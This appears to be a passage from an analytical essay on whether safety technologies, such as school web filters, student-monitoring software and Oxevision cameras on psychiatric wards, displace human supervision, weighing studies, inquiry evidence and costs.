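Returning to test centres can make exams harder to reach. LSAC allows remote testing for some candidates with disabilities and for those who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. However, its *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 99.7 percent of domestic candidates in one large sitting lived within three hours. ACCA students who responded to the change in PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* wanted more centres. Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure*, disputes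 the need for the move, arguing that several layers of security can protect remote exams, but works for PSI, a company that delivers tests. The provost in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) objects that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills.

Invigilators in a room can also miss cheating. Glasses with built-in AI could let a candidate get help while appearing only to read the exam paper. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an expert called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg". England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has told exam boards to train invigilators before the summer 2027 exams to stop candidates cheating with wearable technology, according to Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026).

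## Web filters and monitoring software in schools

Schools use two kinds of software to keep pupils safe online. A web filter blocks sites, such as pornographic ones, without an adult having to act. Monitoring software scans what pupils search for and write, and sends staff an alert with the pupil's name when something looks dangerous. Like software that monitors exams, it protects pupils only if a person responds to the alert. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) treat filters and monitoring software as separate products and consider monitoring more invasive.

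Teachers or parents who trust a web filter may stop looking at children's screens. Monitoring software could instead increase supervision by giving staff something new to look at, unless a school buys it instead of hiring people, or unless adults come to rely on it to notice trouble.

### Locked-down and managed schools

The best-known evidence on school filters comes from *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), a report by Ofsted, the inspectorate for schools in England. Inspectors spent a day at each of 35 schools between April and July 2009. They visited 20 primary schools, 13 secondary schools, a special school and a pupil referral unit, which teaches children outside mainstream schools. They watched lessons, read policies and talked to staff and pupils.

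Thirteen schools had "locked down" systems, in which someone had to unblock almost every site before pupils could use it. "Managed" systems blocked fewer sites and left more to pupils' judgement. Inspectors rated online safety outstanding in five schools, good in 16, satisfactory in 13 and inadequate in one. The five rated outstanding all had managed systems. Ofsted concluded that locked-down systems kept pupils safe in school but left them "more vulnerable overall" by giving them too few chances to learn to handle risk.

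The ratings are weak support for this. If the 22 schools that weren't locked down all had managed systems, there would be about an 8 percent chance that all five outstanding schools were among them even if the type of filter had no bearing on the ratings. Ofsted didn't choose the schools at random, and it left out those that had failed their previous inspection. It also doesn't give the ratings of the 13 locked-down schools, so nothing shows that they were the same 13 schools that were rated satisfactory.

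The same inspectors judged the schools' provision and the pupils' knowledge on the same visits. They valued schools that helped pupils take responsibility for their own safety, and a locked-down system gives pupils less responsibility almost by definition. The outstanding schools also differed in that their staff shared responsibility for online safety and taught it through a planned curriculum. A school with confident, well-trained staff may be more willing to loosen its filter, in which case the training could explain both the managed system and the pupils' knowledge.

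Inspectors didn't count harms outside school, so "more vulnerable overall" is a prediction based on what pupils knew, though a plausible one because they spend most of their time elsewhere. Suppose a group of pupils would run into 100 online dangers in a year, 20 at school and 80 elsewhere. If a managed filter blocks 15 of the 20 and a locked-down filter blocks all of them, the stricter filter prevents five more. A rise of just over 6 percent in the dangers pupils meet elsewhere would cancel that advantage. In Ofsted's survey, most of the incidents that schools discussed involved instant chat, and students at one secondary school said that most of the incidents they knew about had started outside school.

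The survey provides even less evidence on whether filters displace adults, because Ofsted didn't measure how closely teachers watched pupils' screens under either system. In one respect, locked-down filters took more staff effort. Teachers or technicians usually had to vet the sites, and older students in two schools complained that they had to ask for relevant pages to be unblocked. Ofsted was worried that pupils had never acquired the skill, which is closer to deskilling than to a loss of supervision.

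Three primary schools with looser filters taught pupils to activate a cartoon character that covered the screen if they came across an unsuitable page, which gave them time to tell an adult. Teachers could then deal with a danger that a stricter filter might have hidden from both them and the child.

### Filters at home

Homes are an easier place than schools to study whether filters reduce harm at all, because some families have filters and others don't. Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* used interviews from 2015 with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and a parent of each. Of the parents, 115 said they used their internet provider's filter, 277 said they didn't, and 123 didn't know. Seventy-one adolescents reported at least one bad experience online in the past year, such as a frightening video or an unwelcome sexual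 image. Adolescents in homes with filters were no less likely to report one.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. At the overall rate, about 16 adolescents in the 115 homes with filters would have had a bad experience. If the filters had prevented a quarter of these, 12 would have remained, and a count of that size often varies by four through chance alone.

Przybylski and Nash also published a larger study, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, which looked only at sexual material. They first analysed a 2010 survey of more than 13,000 children aged 11 to 16 in 25 European countries, including Turkey. In the previous year, 16 percent of children in homes with filters had seen sexual images, compared with 23 percent in homes without. If filters caused the whole difference, about 15 households would have to use one to protect one child. The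 researchers had decided that filters would be worthwhile only if that number was ten or fewer.

Even this small effect is probably an overestimate, because the comparison doesn't adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were almost five times as likely as 11-year-olds to have seen sexual images. If the survey had equal numbers of children at each age and filters had no effect, these differences alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points, nearly half the gap in the data.

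The researchers then surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, after publishing their analysis plan. This time, the share who had seen sexual images in the previous six months was 39 percent both in homes with filters and in homes without. For violent sexual images, the figure was 14 percent in homes with filters and 7 percent in homes without. Some parents may have turned on a filter after discovering a problem, and a one-time survey can't separate that from harm caused by the filter. Adolescents also use phones outside the home and may not report everything they see.

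Neither study measured whether parents with filters talked less to their children about the internet or watched them less. Przybylski and Nash suggest that filters may reassure parents, and Viscusi thought medicine caps made parents careless by reassuring them. If parents did relax, that could explain why filters showed no benefit even if they worked. Other possible explanations are that filters missed many images or that friends shared them at school. A better test would record how often parents discuss and check what their children do online, before and after a filter is switched on. Britain's major internet providers now filter new household connections by default, so researchers could find families who got a filter without choosing one.

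### Alerts about what pupils write

Monitoring software grew partly out of filtering. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) describes how GoGuardian started by filtering pornography. After a student at a school testing the software died by suicide, an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. GoGuardian then built a system to look for signs of self-harm. The system first matched keywords, which produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, and GoGuardian later added AI to make the alerts more accurate.

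Most American secondary schools now use something similar. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation that has criticised such monitoring, surveyed teachers and parents in summer 2025 for *Hand in Hand*. Eighty-nine percent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said their school monitored students' online activity. Only half of parents said their child's school did this, and another quarter weren't sure. Parents who don't know about the software can't relax their supervision because of it, which limits how much it could displace at home.

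Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, covers about six million students in 1,500 school districts. According to Bryan and Lurye (2025) in *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*, its algorithm scans what students search for and write on school devices and accounts. When it detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think the problem may be serious, they alert the school, and they call school officials if the danger seems imminent.

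Many companies don't advertise a human check of this kind. O'Daffer and colleagues studied the websites of 14 companies in 2024 and found that only six described a team of human reviewers. They counted Gaggle among the eight that didn't, which conflicts with Bryan and Lurye's account. Since a website may leave out such details, more than six of the companies probably have human reviewers.

Even with reviewers, many alerts turn out to be harmless. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. They didn't dismiss the other 400 or so, a much better yield than the California bar got from its exam flags. A district can accept many false alarms if they do little damage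 and the other alerts concern suicide.

Some false alarms do a lot of damage. In Lawrence, staff called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from the students' accounts, and they cleared themselves with copies they had saved elsewhere. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 over an offensive joke she had typed to friends on a school account. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was strip-searched and couldn't speak to them until the next day. The software was only partly to blame, because state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

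Other alerts have led to help. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls about an alert. In another Washington district, a student who may have been trafficked wrote messages on a monitored account, knowing staff would read them. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Some of those may have saved lives, but Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic, so the count doesn't measure benefit.

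None of these examples shows how many students a friend, parent or teacher would have helped anyway. The school officials Bryan and Lurye interviewed believed the software had saved lives but didn't track its effectiveness. In 2023, RAND, an American research institute, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive, RAND still considered the tools potentially useful for preventing suicide, although parents and others it interviewed worried about the lack of research on accuracy.

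### Counsellors, teachers and trust

Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle costs $328,036, which Bryan and Lurye say is about the cost of employing one extra counsellor. There is no report that the district cut a post to pay for it. But money spent on software can't pay for a counsellor, and according to an essay in Time, school leaders often buy the software because they are short of money and staff. If a district would otherwise have hired somebody, the software has displaced supervision even though nobody lost a job. Staffing records wouldn't show this, because they don't include people the district decided not to hire.

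A counsellor and a monitoring program are also poor substitutes for each other. Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver students in a year, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. One more counsellor couldn't read everything that roughly 22,000 students write, and the software can't talk to a student in distress. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

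Where counsellors do respond, the software seems to add supervision. The Vancouver counsellor received three or four alerts a month, and the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Another counsellor said that alerts, even mild ones, gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. Three or four alerts a month is a modest workload, but it could be much heavier where staff have to sort the alerts themselves. If staff in Lawrence spent 15 minutes on each alert, they would need about 30 hours a month, almost 20 of them for nonissues.

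CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) found that schools generally expected teachers to respond to monitoring alerts but had trained few of them to do so privately and securely. Teachers also said that schools used monitoring for discipline more often than for safety. Time spent following up a swear word may count as more supervision without making any student safer.

Alerts don't guarantee that a school will act on what it learns, either. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received nearly 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. A student there died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying, and a federal investigation found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Families had reported the harassment in person, so better detection wouldn't have fixed the problem. The district's technology director told Bryan and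 Lurye that the software was only one tool and couldn't solve bullying.

Monitoring may also weaken supervision by making students less open with adults. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised students confidentiality on a mental health assignment, without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software then alerted officials to something a student disclosed. The district stopped using Gaggle in 2023, partly because it feared damaging students' relationships with adults. In Owasso, one student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. CDT found in 2022 that about half of students were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they knew the school was monitoring them.

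Staff may be trying as hard as ever while students tell them less, so this is different from complacency. The Vancouver counsellor said students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. If they move to a private phone, the school loses the alert, and if they also stop confiding in teachers, it loses a warning it would have had before it bought the software. Schools could check for this by comparing how many concerns reach counsellors from teachers, friends and the students themselves before and after monitoring begins.

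### Who reads alerts at night

Students use school laptops in the evening, when teachers have gone home. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 12 offered monitoring around the clock, and 10 offered to send alerts to designated school staff after hours. In CDT's 2025 survey, 39 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring said it continued outside school hours.

Someone therefore has to be on call. According to Bryan and Lurye, Gaggle's alerts often reach school staff on their phones late at night, and the company may ask the police to check on the student if nobody answers an urgent call. CDT reported in 2022 that 37 percent of teachers at schools with out-of-hours monitoring said alerts went directly to the police. An officer can reach a child at midnight when a counsellor can't, but is less likely to know the child or to recognise that a message was a joke.

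Schools didn't watch students at home before they had this software, so its use at night has extended their supervision. But it could displace supervision by parents. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) warn in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that many parents don't know the software exists, and those who do may expect the school to call if anything is wrong. No one has measured whether parents check on their children less because of it.

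### The Baltimore County gun alarm

A false alarm can do harm even when human reviewers get the answer right. On 20 October 2025, software that scans security-camera footage for guns raised an alert over a 16-year-old student's crisp packet at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina public schools debate AI and technological approach to safety*, police officers apprehended the student with their guns drawn, searched him, found nothing and then showed him the picture that had brought them there.

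The school district's security staff had already looked at the image, seen no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal hadn't realised this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support from the local precinct. Omnilert, which makes the software, said the software had worked as intended because its purpose is to show people an image quickly.

Nothing suggests that anyone at the school was watching less carefully because of the software. The reviewers did their job, but their decision didn't reach the person who was about to act. The district could have withheld alerts from principals until a reviewer had confirmed them, although that would delay the response when a gun is real. The break-even formula leaves out harms like this one, which the guardrail and people's response to it caused.

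### England's rules and training

In England, schools must provide both technology and staff oversight. The statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education* (September 2025 edition), tells schools to have appropriate filtering and monitoring, review how well they work, and train staff in online safety. It gives lead responsibility to each school's designated safeguarding lead, the senior staff member in charge of child protection, and warns against blocking so much that it restricts teaching. The Department for Education's accompanying standards call for a review at least once a year. They also count a teacher walking around and looking at screens as monitoring, so a school can comply without replacing that teacher with software.

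Schools have found the technology easier to provide than the training. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, runs 360 degree safe, a free tool that schools use to rate themselves on 21 aspects of online safety. *UK Schools Online Safety Policy & Practice Assessment 2021* (Phippen, 2021) and *England Schools Online Safety Policy & Practice Assessment 2025* (Phippen, 2025) report the share of schools that had no practice in place or were still developing it.

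| Aspect | 2021 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| Monitoring | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Staff training | Over 40% | 29% |

The 2025 figures cover every school that has ever rated itself on that aspect, including some that last used the tool years ago. Among entries made after 2023, fewer than 10 percent of schools lacked staff training, which is probably closer to the current rate. Participation is also voluntary. Nearly 13,000 schools and colleges have accounts, but only 8,888 accounts show that a review has begun. Because schools rate themselves, some may hesitate to admit neglecting a statutory duty.

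Filters take less time to install than training takes to set up, so schools that valued both equally would still have filters first, and a gap between technology and training doesn't show that one displaced the other. If filters had made schools complacent about training, it should have stagnated or declined once almost every school had a filter. Instead, the share of schools without training fell from more than 70 percent around 2010, when Ofsted also found training to be the weakest part of schools' provision. Phippen attributes much of the improvement to statutory duties and inspections. Training is only a rough guide to supervision, however, because teachers who attend a course every year may still not check pupils' screens.

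Filtering and monitoring have changed little in the same period. They had less room to improve because their ratings were already high, but Phippen also observes that schools rarely modify them after installing them. An annual review matters most for a filter that is rarely modified, because pupils keep finding new sites and apps after the staff who installed it have stopped thinking about it.

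## Camera monitoring on psychiatric wards

A fall in supervision should be easier to detect on a psychiatric ward than in a school, provided the ward's check sheets are accurate. Ward staff decide in advance how often somebody must check each patient and sign a sheet after every check, whereas nobody records how often a teacher glances at pupils' screens.

Nurses call their checks on patients observations. In English hospitals the lightest level usually means a check every 30 to 60 minutes. Patients at greater risk are checked every 15 to 30 minutes, and those at the highest risk have a member of staff with them continuously, within sight or arm's reach. Staff are supposed to make the checks in person. Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse, explained why in expert evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of patients under Essex mental health services between 2000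 and 2023. She said that an observation establishes only where a patient was at a certain time, and that staff find out how the patient is through engagement, such as comforting someone in distress or helping someone who has stopped eating.

Oxevision is a camera system for patients' bedrooms, made by Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. Half of England's mental health trusts, the bodies that run NHS psychiatric hospitals, have used it, according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. The software alerts staff to certain events, such as a patient spending more than three minutes in the bathroom. Staff can also open a brief video view of the room, and the system can measure a patient's pulse and breathing rate from the picture. In ordinary bedrooms these are one-off readings, so no alarm sounds if a patient's breathing slows a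 minute later, although a nurse who has just seen a normal reading might easily assume that one would.

North East London's trust told staff that the cameras were a "safety net" between observations and did not replace them, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). This use is sensible because a patient whom a nurse visits for one minute in every 15 is out of sight for the other 14, when an alert could bring help. But the video view also lets a nurse look at a patient without leaving the office, so the cameras can displace the checks they are meant to supplement.

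### Checks made from a screen

In December 2023 a coroner reported on the death of Morgan-Rose Hart, a detained patient whom staff had found unresponsive at the Derwent Centre in Essex in July 2022. According to a summary of the report by the charity Patient Safety Learning, staff had left Hart unobserved in the bathroom for about 50 minutes, although the three-minute alert required them to check on her in person, and had falsified her observation records. The coroner thought entries on patients' observation sheets should have made the trust suspect that some staff were using Oxevision instead of face-to-face checks, and was still concerned about this when the report came out.

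This concern is about ward practice. The coroner did not find that reliance on cameras caused Hart's death. A false entry shows that nobody made the check as recorded, but whoever wrote it may have looked at a screen or done nothing. The system's bathroom alert did cover this danger, but the response still depended on somebody walking to the room.

The inquest into the death of Michael Nolan, another Essex patient, also raised the question of whether staff had used the cameras instead of visiting patients. The most direct evidence came in July 2026, when Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, confirmed to the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that she had used Oxevision to carry out level 2 observations, the intermittent checks for patients at raised risk. These included the checks she had to make on Adam Steel, who later died. Her only training had been a demonstration by another healthcare assistant,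 and she did not recall ever receiving the trust's written procedure. Archibald could not tell from the records whether staff had made even remote checks on Steel. His case is good evidence that at least one person used the screen instead of visiting, but it doesn't establish what happened at each check he was due.

In other cases the complaint is that staff didn't respond to an alert. Nina Ali, a lawyer for many of the families, told the Press Association that staff muted alerts and left Elise Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. Sophie Alderman's mother says the alert function failed her daughter when it mattered most, and that the camera deepened her daughter's fear of being spied on, which was part of her illness. If she is right about the fear, the camera added to the harm staff were supposed to prevent, whether or not they watched less.

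Staff can ignore alerts without trusting the machine too much. Dawn Low, who worked on an Essex ward, told the inquiry that she had done several shifts before she knew what Oxevision was. She said the noise was constant and her colleagues seemed to be carrying on and ignoring it. The alerts apparently meant nothing to them, so this doesn't sound like complacency. Better training and fewer false alarms might fix that problem, but they would do less to change the behaviour of a nurse who knows what the system is for and uses it to avoid checking on patients in person.

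Archibald has used Oxevision on her own ward and supports assistive technology in general. In her experience, the system works only if the ward assigns somebody to carry the portable device and answer its alerts. "It's added an extra layer of work," she said, and she hadn't found it saved time. If a ward installs the cameras without providing that person, its staff have to answer alerts as well as watch patients, and they may neglect either task.

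### Missed checks before the cameras

Nobody can say how much supervision the cameras displaced without knowing how often staff skipped or falsified checks before wards had cameras. Essex staff told the inquiry about missed checks but gave no rates. Brian O'Donnell said that at times it was practically impossible to see every patient as often as required. Louise Borton knew of concerns that colleagues wrote up observations later than the time they entered on the sheet. Every staff witness described understaffing, which can cause missed checks even on a ward without cameras.

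Suppose a ward has 18 patients, six on 15-minute checks and 12 on hourly ones, so staff must make 36 checks an hour. If it takes 90 seconds to walk to a room and exchange a few words, the checks occupy one person for 54 minutes of every hour. If they can be done by looking at a screen for 15 seconds each, they take nine minutes. Staff with other work to do have a strong reason to use the screen, even if they don't believe it is as good as a visit.

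The effect of cameras on patients depends heavily on how many checks staff made in person before. Suppose staff must make 100 checks, and with cameras they make 50 in person, make 45 from the screen and miss five. If they previously made 70 in person and missed 30, the 45 screen checks have replaced only 20 visits. For the checks as a whole to be no worse than before, each screen check must be at least 44 percent as good as a visit at finding a patient in danger. If staff previously made 95 in person and missed five, the screen checks have replaced 45 visits, and each must be as good as a visit. Cameras might well make patients safer in the first case, but they almost certainly wouldn't in the second unless the alerts made up for the lost visits.

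A screen check is less useful than a visit for some dangers. It can show that a patient is in bed and breathing, but it can't calm somebody down or reveal that a patient who is lying still has had terrible news from home. The system mostly doesn't cover these dangers, so a ward could have fewer undetected falls while its nurses knew their patients less well.

Cameras could also reduce falsification of records. Zoe Bunting, who worked on an Essex ward during the pilot, thought the system's benefits were minimal and its use intrusive, but she saw one clear advantage in giving staff less scope to fill in records afterwards. In Hart's case, CCTV footage exposed the false entries. Archibald recommends that trusts keep an auditable log of each person's access to Oxevision.

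Trusts could use such logs to measure substitution. An auditor could compare when staff opened the video view with the times on the observation sheets, then check corridor CCTV to see whether anyone went to the door. The inquiry has already seen a simpler check work. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, says it uses Oxevision only at night, for vital signs and certain alerts, but its usage reports for 2024 showed that staff also used it by day. A similar audit on wards without cameras would provide the missing comparison.

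### Did patients come to less harm?

A 2024 study by Ndebele and colleagues at Coventry and Warwickshire's trust reported the most striking figures in Oxevision's favour: in bedrooms, self-harm fell by 44 percent and ligature incidents by 48 percent. They compared the change on one male and one female ward after the cameras were installed with the change on control wards without cameras.

Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, examined this and 44 other papers for the inquiry. They pointed out that self-harm on the camera wards had fallen by only about 22 percent, which was not statistically significant. The study's figure of 44 percent is larger because self-harm on the control wards had risen. If that figure is the ratio of the two changes, the control wards' rate must have gone up by about 39 percent. Chua and colleagues argue in an editorial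 that comparing a reduction on one ward with an increase on another exaggerates the benefit.

Chua's criticism goes a little too far as a general rule. If self-harm had risen for the same reason across the whole hospital, holding it down would be a real achievement. Donnelly said the 22 percent would have impressed her much more if self-harm had risen consistently across many control wards. But with only a few wards, the rise could have come from a change in a handful of patients, and nobody has explained it. Ndebele and colleagues also didn't randomly choose which wards received cameras. The true effect could be 44 percent, but the study is also compatible with a much smaller one.

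Other studies have reported benefits, but their comparisons were even weaker. An earlier study by Ndebele and colleagues covered 31 patients on one male psychiatric intensive care unit, over the year before and the year after installation. Assaults fell, as did the use of rapid sedation after assaults, but the fall in bedroom assaults could have been due to chance. The study had no control ward, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the results.

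Wright and Singh's study of two dementia wards is more relevant to displacement because it recorded staff time as well as harm. After the cameras arrived, patients had fewer falls at night and fewer emergency hospital visits, while hours of enhanced one-to-one observation fell by 71 percent. If Oxevision caused both changes, it displaced a lot of supervision and still made patients safer. That is plausible for falls, because an alert that a frail patient is getting out of bed can bring a nurse in time. But the trust changed its observation policy during the study, so Wright and Singh declined to analyse the staffing figures further. The study also had no control wards, so it can't show how much the cameras contributed to either change.

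Kekic and colleagues pooled incident data from six trusts in a 2026 paper and described a "promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents. They asked for better-controlled studies, since pooling doesn't remove a bias shared by the original before-and-after comparisons. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) links to a critique in which the campaign argues that four of the five safety measures in a pooled analysis showed no statistically significant association. A journal had retracted an earlier version of Kekic's paper because the conflict-of-interest section didn't disclose that some authors worked for Oxehealth. Kekic disagreed with the retraction.

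Two independent reviews found the evidence limited. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues assessed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and found too little evidence to conclude that it improved safety or cut costs. The consultancy SQW examined 68 documents and interviewed 11 people for a rapid review commissioned by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England. SQW noted that much of the evidence came from organisations that either had an interest in the systems or were campaigning against them.

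Whether most of the research has ties to the manufacturer, as critics sometimes say, depends on what counts as a tie. Donnelly and Christodoulou estimated that about a third of the papers they reviewed had a conflict of interest at the time of the work. A lawyer for bereaved families counted more than half, but that included researchers who joined the company later. All four economic studies had a declared conflict. The statisticians noted that company funding is common in medical research and that safeguards exist, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance or hiding from the analyst which group is which. They did not detect a systematic bias in the findings, but there were too few comparable studies to detect one reliably.

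Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the company's Oxevision system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in responding to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said that it had helped to prevent falls on a dementia ward and had freed staff from paperwork, but accepted that it "may not be suitable for everyone". Like the rescue counts from swimming pools, the figure of 1,774 doesn't show how many incidents staff would have caught anyway. It also leaves out the patients whom staff failed to visit because they were relying on the screen.

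Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards. The company's barrister suggested to the statisticians that such trials are especially difficult in psychiatry, where some patients can't give informed consent and there are few beds. Donnelly agreed that it would be challenging but said that researchers could randomise patients or rooms. They would also have to decide whether remote checks would replace visits or add to them. This matters because a trial that ensured every visit took place would measure the cameras' effect on well-supervised patients. Any benefit it found might disappear on an ordinary ward where nurses stay in the office.

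Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the evidence gives "limited and cautious support" for using the system, and rated the support for some improvement in safety as low to moderate. Their assessment seems right, but it applies to harm as a whole. None of the studies they discussed recorded whether individual checks took place in person, from a screen or not at all, so they provide little evidence about displacement.

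### Savings from fewer hours of observation

Trusts told staff that Oxevision did not replace observations. The published economic case for it nevertheless depends on staff spending fewer hours observing patients.

Malcolm and colleagues, economists at a consultancy that Oxehealth funded for the work, built two models of what hospitals might save. They estimated that an average psychiatric intensive care ward would save about £72,000 a year. When they counted only statistically significant effects, which excluded the reduction in one-to-one observation, the saving fell to £1,140. More than 98 percent of the expected saving therefore came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. At the model's night-time rate of £30 an hour, the difference would pay for about 2,360 hours of observation a year, or six and a half hours a day.

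The reduction in one-to-one hours was very uncertain. The model assumed a 7 percent fall on these wards, but the data were also compatible with a 41 percent rise. The other model, for acute adult wards, assumed a 20 percent fall, with a range from a 36 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. Without the assumed fall, the system no longer saved money on acute adult wards. In July 2026, the journal retracted a fourth economic study, by Buckley and colleagues, over its data, assumptions and handling of competing interests.

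One-to-one hours may fall without anyone breaking the rules, because doctors may put fewer patients under continuous observation if the cameras prevent incidents. Donnelly also pointed out that some patients might benefit from uninterrupted sleep, though others might feel that nobody was looking after them. In the models, hospitals kept staffing at a safe level and saved money by hiring fewer agency workers. But a manager who bought the system expecting these savings has a reason to reduce one-to-one observation before knowing whether patients need less of it.

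Not every trust bought Oxevision to save money. Oxford Health's trust planned its pilot in the hope that the system would help patients sleep, give them more privacy and shorten their stays. The trusts' statements to the inquiry also contain no evidence that any of them cut permanent posts because of the cameras. The published models show a clear financial motive, but it is unclear how far that motive influenced decisions on the wards.

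The savings would also shrink if patients refused the cameras. A ward might pay the same licence fee for a system that was off in half its bedrooms, while staff still had to visit the patients in those rooms as often as before.

### Trusts that kept, restricted or ended the cameras

Trusts have looked at much the same evidence and reached different decisions. The inquiry asked several of them for their policies in 2026.

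| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Patient consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Opt-in, with exceptions |
| Essex | Bedrooms | Opt-in since 2026 |
| Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys | Wards at night, under review | Opt-out, but staff can overrule patients |
| North East London | Seclusion and police place-of-safety rooms | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion rooms | Not always sought |
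| Leicestershire | Nowhere, after a pilot | – |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | – |

The last two rows have different explanations. Leicestershire decided the evidence was too weak, and it already had other technology that served some of the same purposes. South London and Maudsley stopped because one specially built unit closed when its only patient moved out, and its seclusion room moved to a suite without the cameras. It reported no problems with the system, so its decision isn't evidence against Oxevision.

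North East London's change of mind is the most informative. In its 2021 safety assessment, the trust recognised that staff might fail to act when the system showed a patient at risk, but rated the danger as acceptable. It installed the full system in bedrooms on 13 wards during 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, while the trust was considering a new four-year contract, an internal review recommended removing Oxevision from all bedrooms. The reviewers found too little evidence that it achieved its aims, doubted that patients had consented freely, and were worried about its effects on safety and personal care.

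The same trust kept the cameras in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may be a danger to others. This distinction is reasonable because nurses may not be able to take the pulse of a violent or very frightened patient without risking injury. The camera can provide a reading they would otherwise lack, and it has less existing supervision to displace. Even so, East London, which uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, told the inquiry of an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

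NHS England, which oversees the health service, wrote to trusts about the cameras in September 2023 and published principles for digital technology on mental health wards in 2025. It asked trusts to respect patients' rights, seek informed consent and justify the technology for each patient rather than impose it on a whole ward. It also described the technology as a support for staff, not a substitute for them. That principle addresses what the coroner feared in Hart's case, but it is hard to enforce unless someone compares the camera's log with the observation sheet.

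The Essex trust changed its policy after the health service ombudsman upheld a patient's complaint. Stop Oxevision reports that in March 2026 the ombudsman told the trust to compensate the patient, known as Miss B, and revise its policy. In a rapid review, the trust considered pausing the system altogether, but chose to keep Oxevision and leave it switched off until a patient gives informed consent. The new rule protects privacy better than the old one, but it could improve or weaken supervision. Staff must now visit every patient who declines, and may therefore visit the others more often. But they may also lose track of who is on camera, and assume that an alert would sound in a room where the system is off.

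In December 2025, lawyers for Stop Oxevision and several bereaved families asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms within three months. The chair, Baroness Lampard, took more evidence instead. The inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) announced a further session from 5 October on observations, technology and resuscitation, to consider recommendations before the final report. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that Lampard would make these recommendations if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". By 20 October, families' lawyers were asking for a suspension across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026).

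Suspending the system would stop staff from using cameras in place of in-person checks, but it would also remove the alerts, and it wouldn't give an understaffed ward more people to make the checks. If staff were using the screen because they couldn't get round all the rooms in time, they would replace some remote checks with visits but miss others, leaving the observation sheet blank or filling it in falsely. A trust that switches the system off therefore needs to audit its observations as carefully as one that keeps it on.

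## Content moderation with fewer human reviewers

Social media companies have been more open about replacing people than NHS trusts, which told nurses that cameras would not replace their checks. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI to police posts and less on the outside companies that supply most of its reviewers. By June, language models had reportedly taken over about half of the reviews people used to do. Human supervision has clearly fallen, but it is much harder to tell whether users now see more harmful posts.

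### From detection to appeal

Software scans new posts for possible rule violations, and users report others. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company's software normally sends suspect videos to human reviewers, who decide whether to remove them. Software can also remove some posts by itself, such as copies of an image that a reviewer has already found to break the rules. Users can usually appeal a removal, and a person normally decides the appeal.

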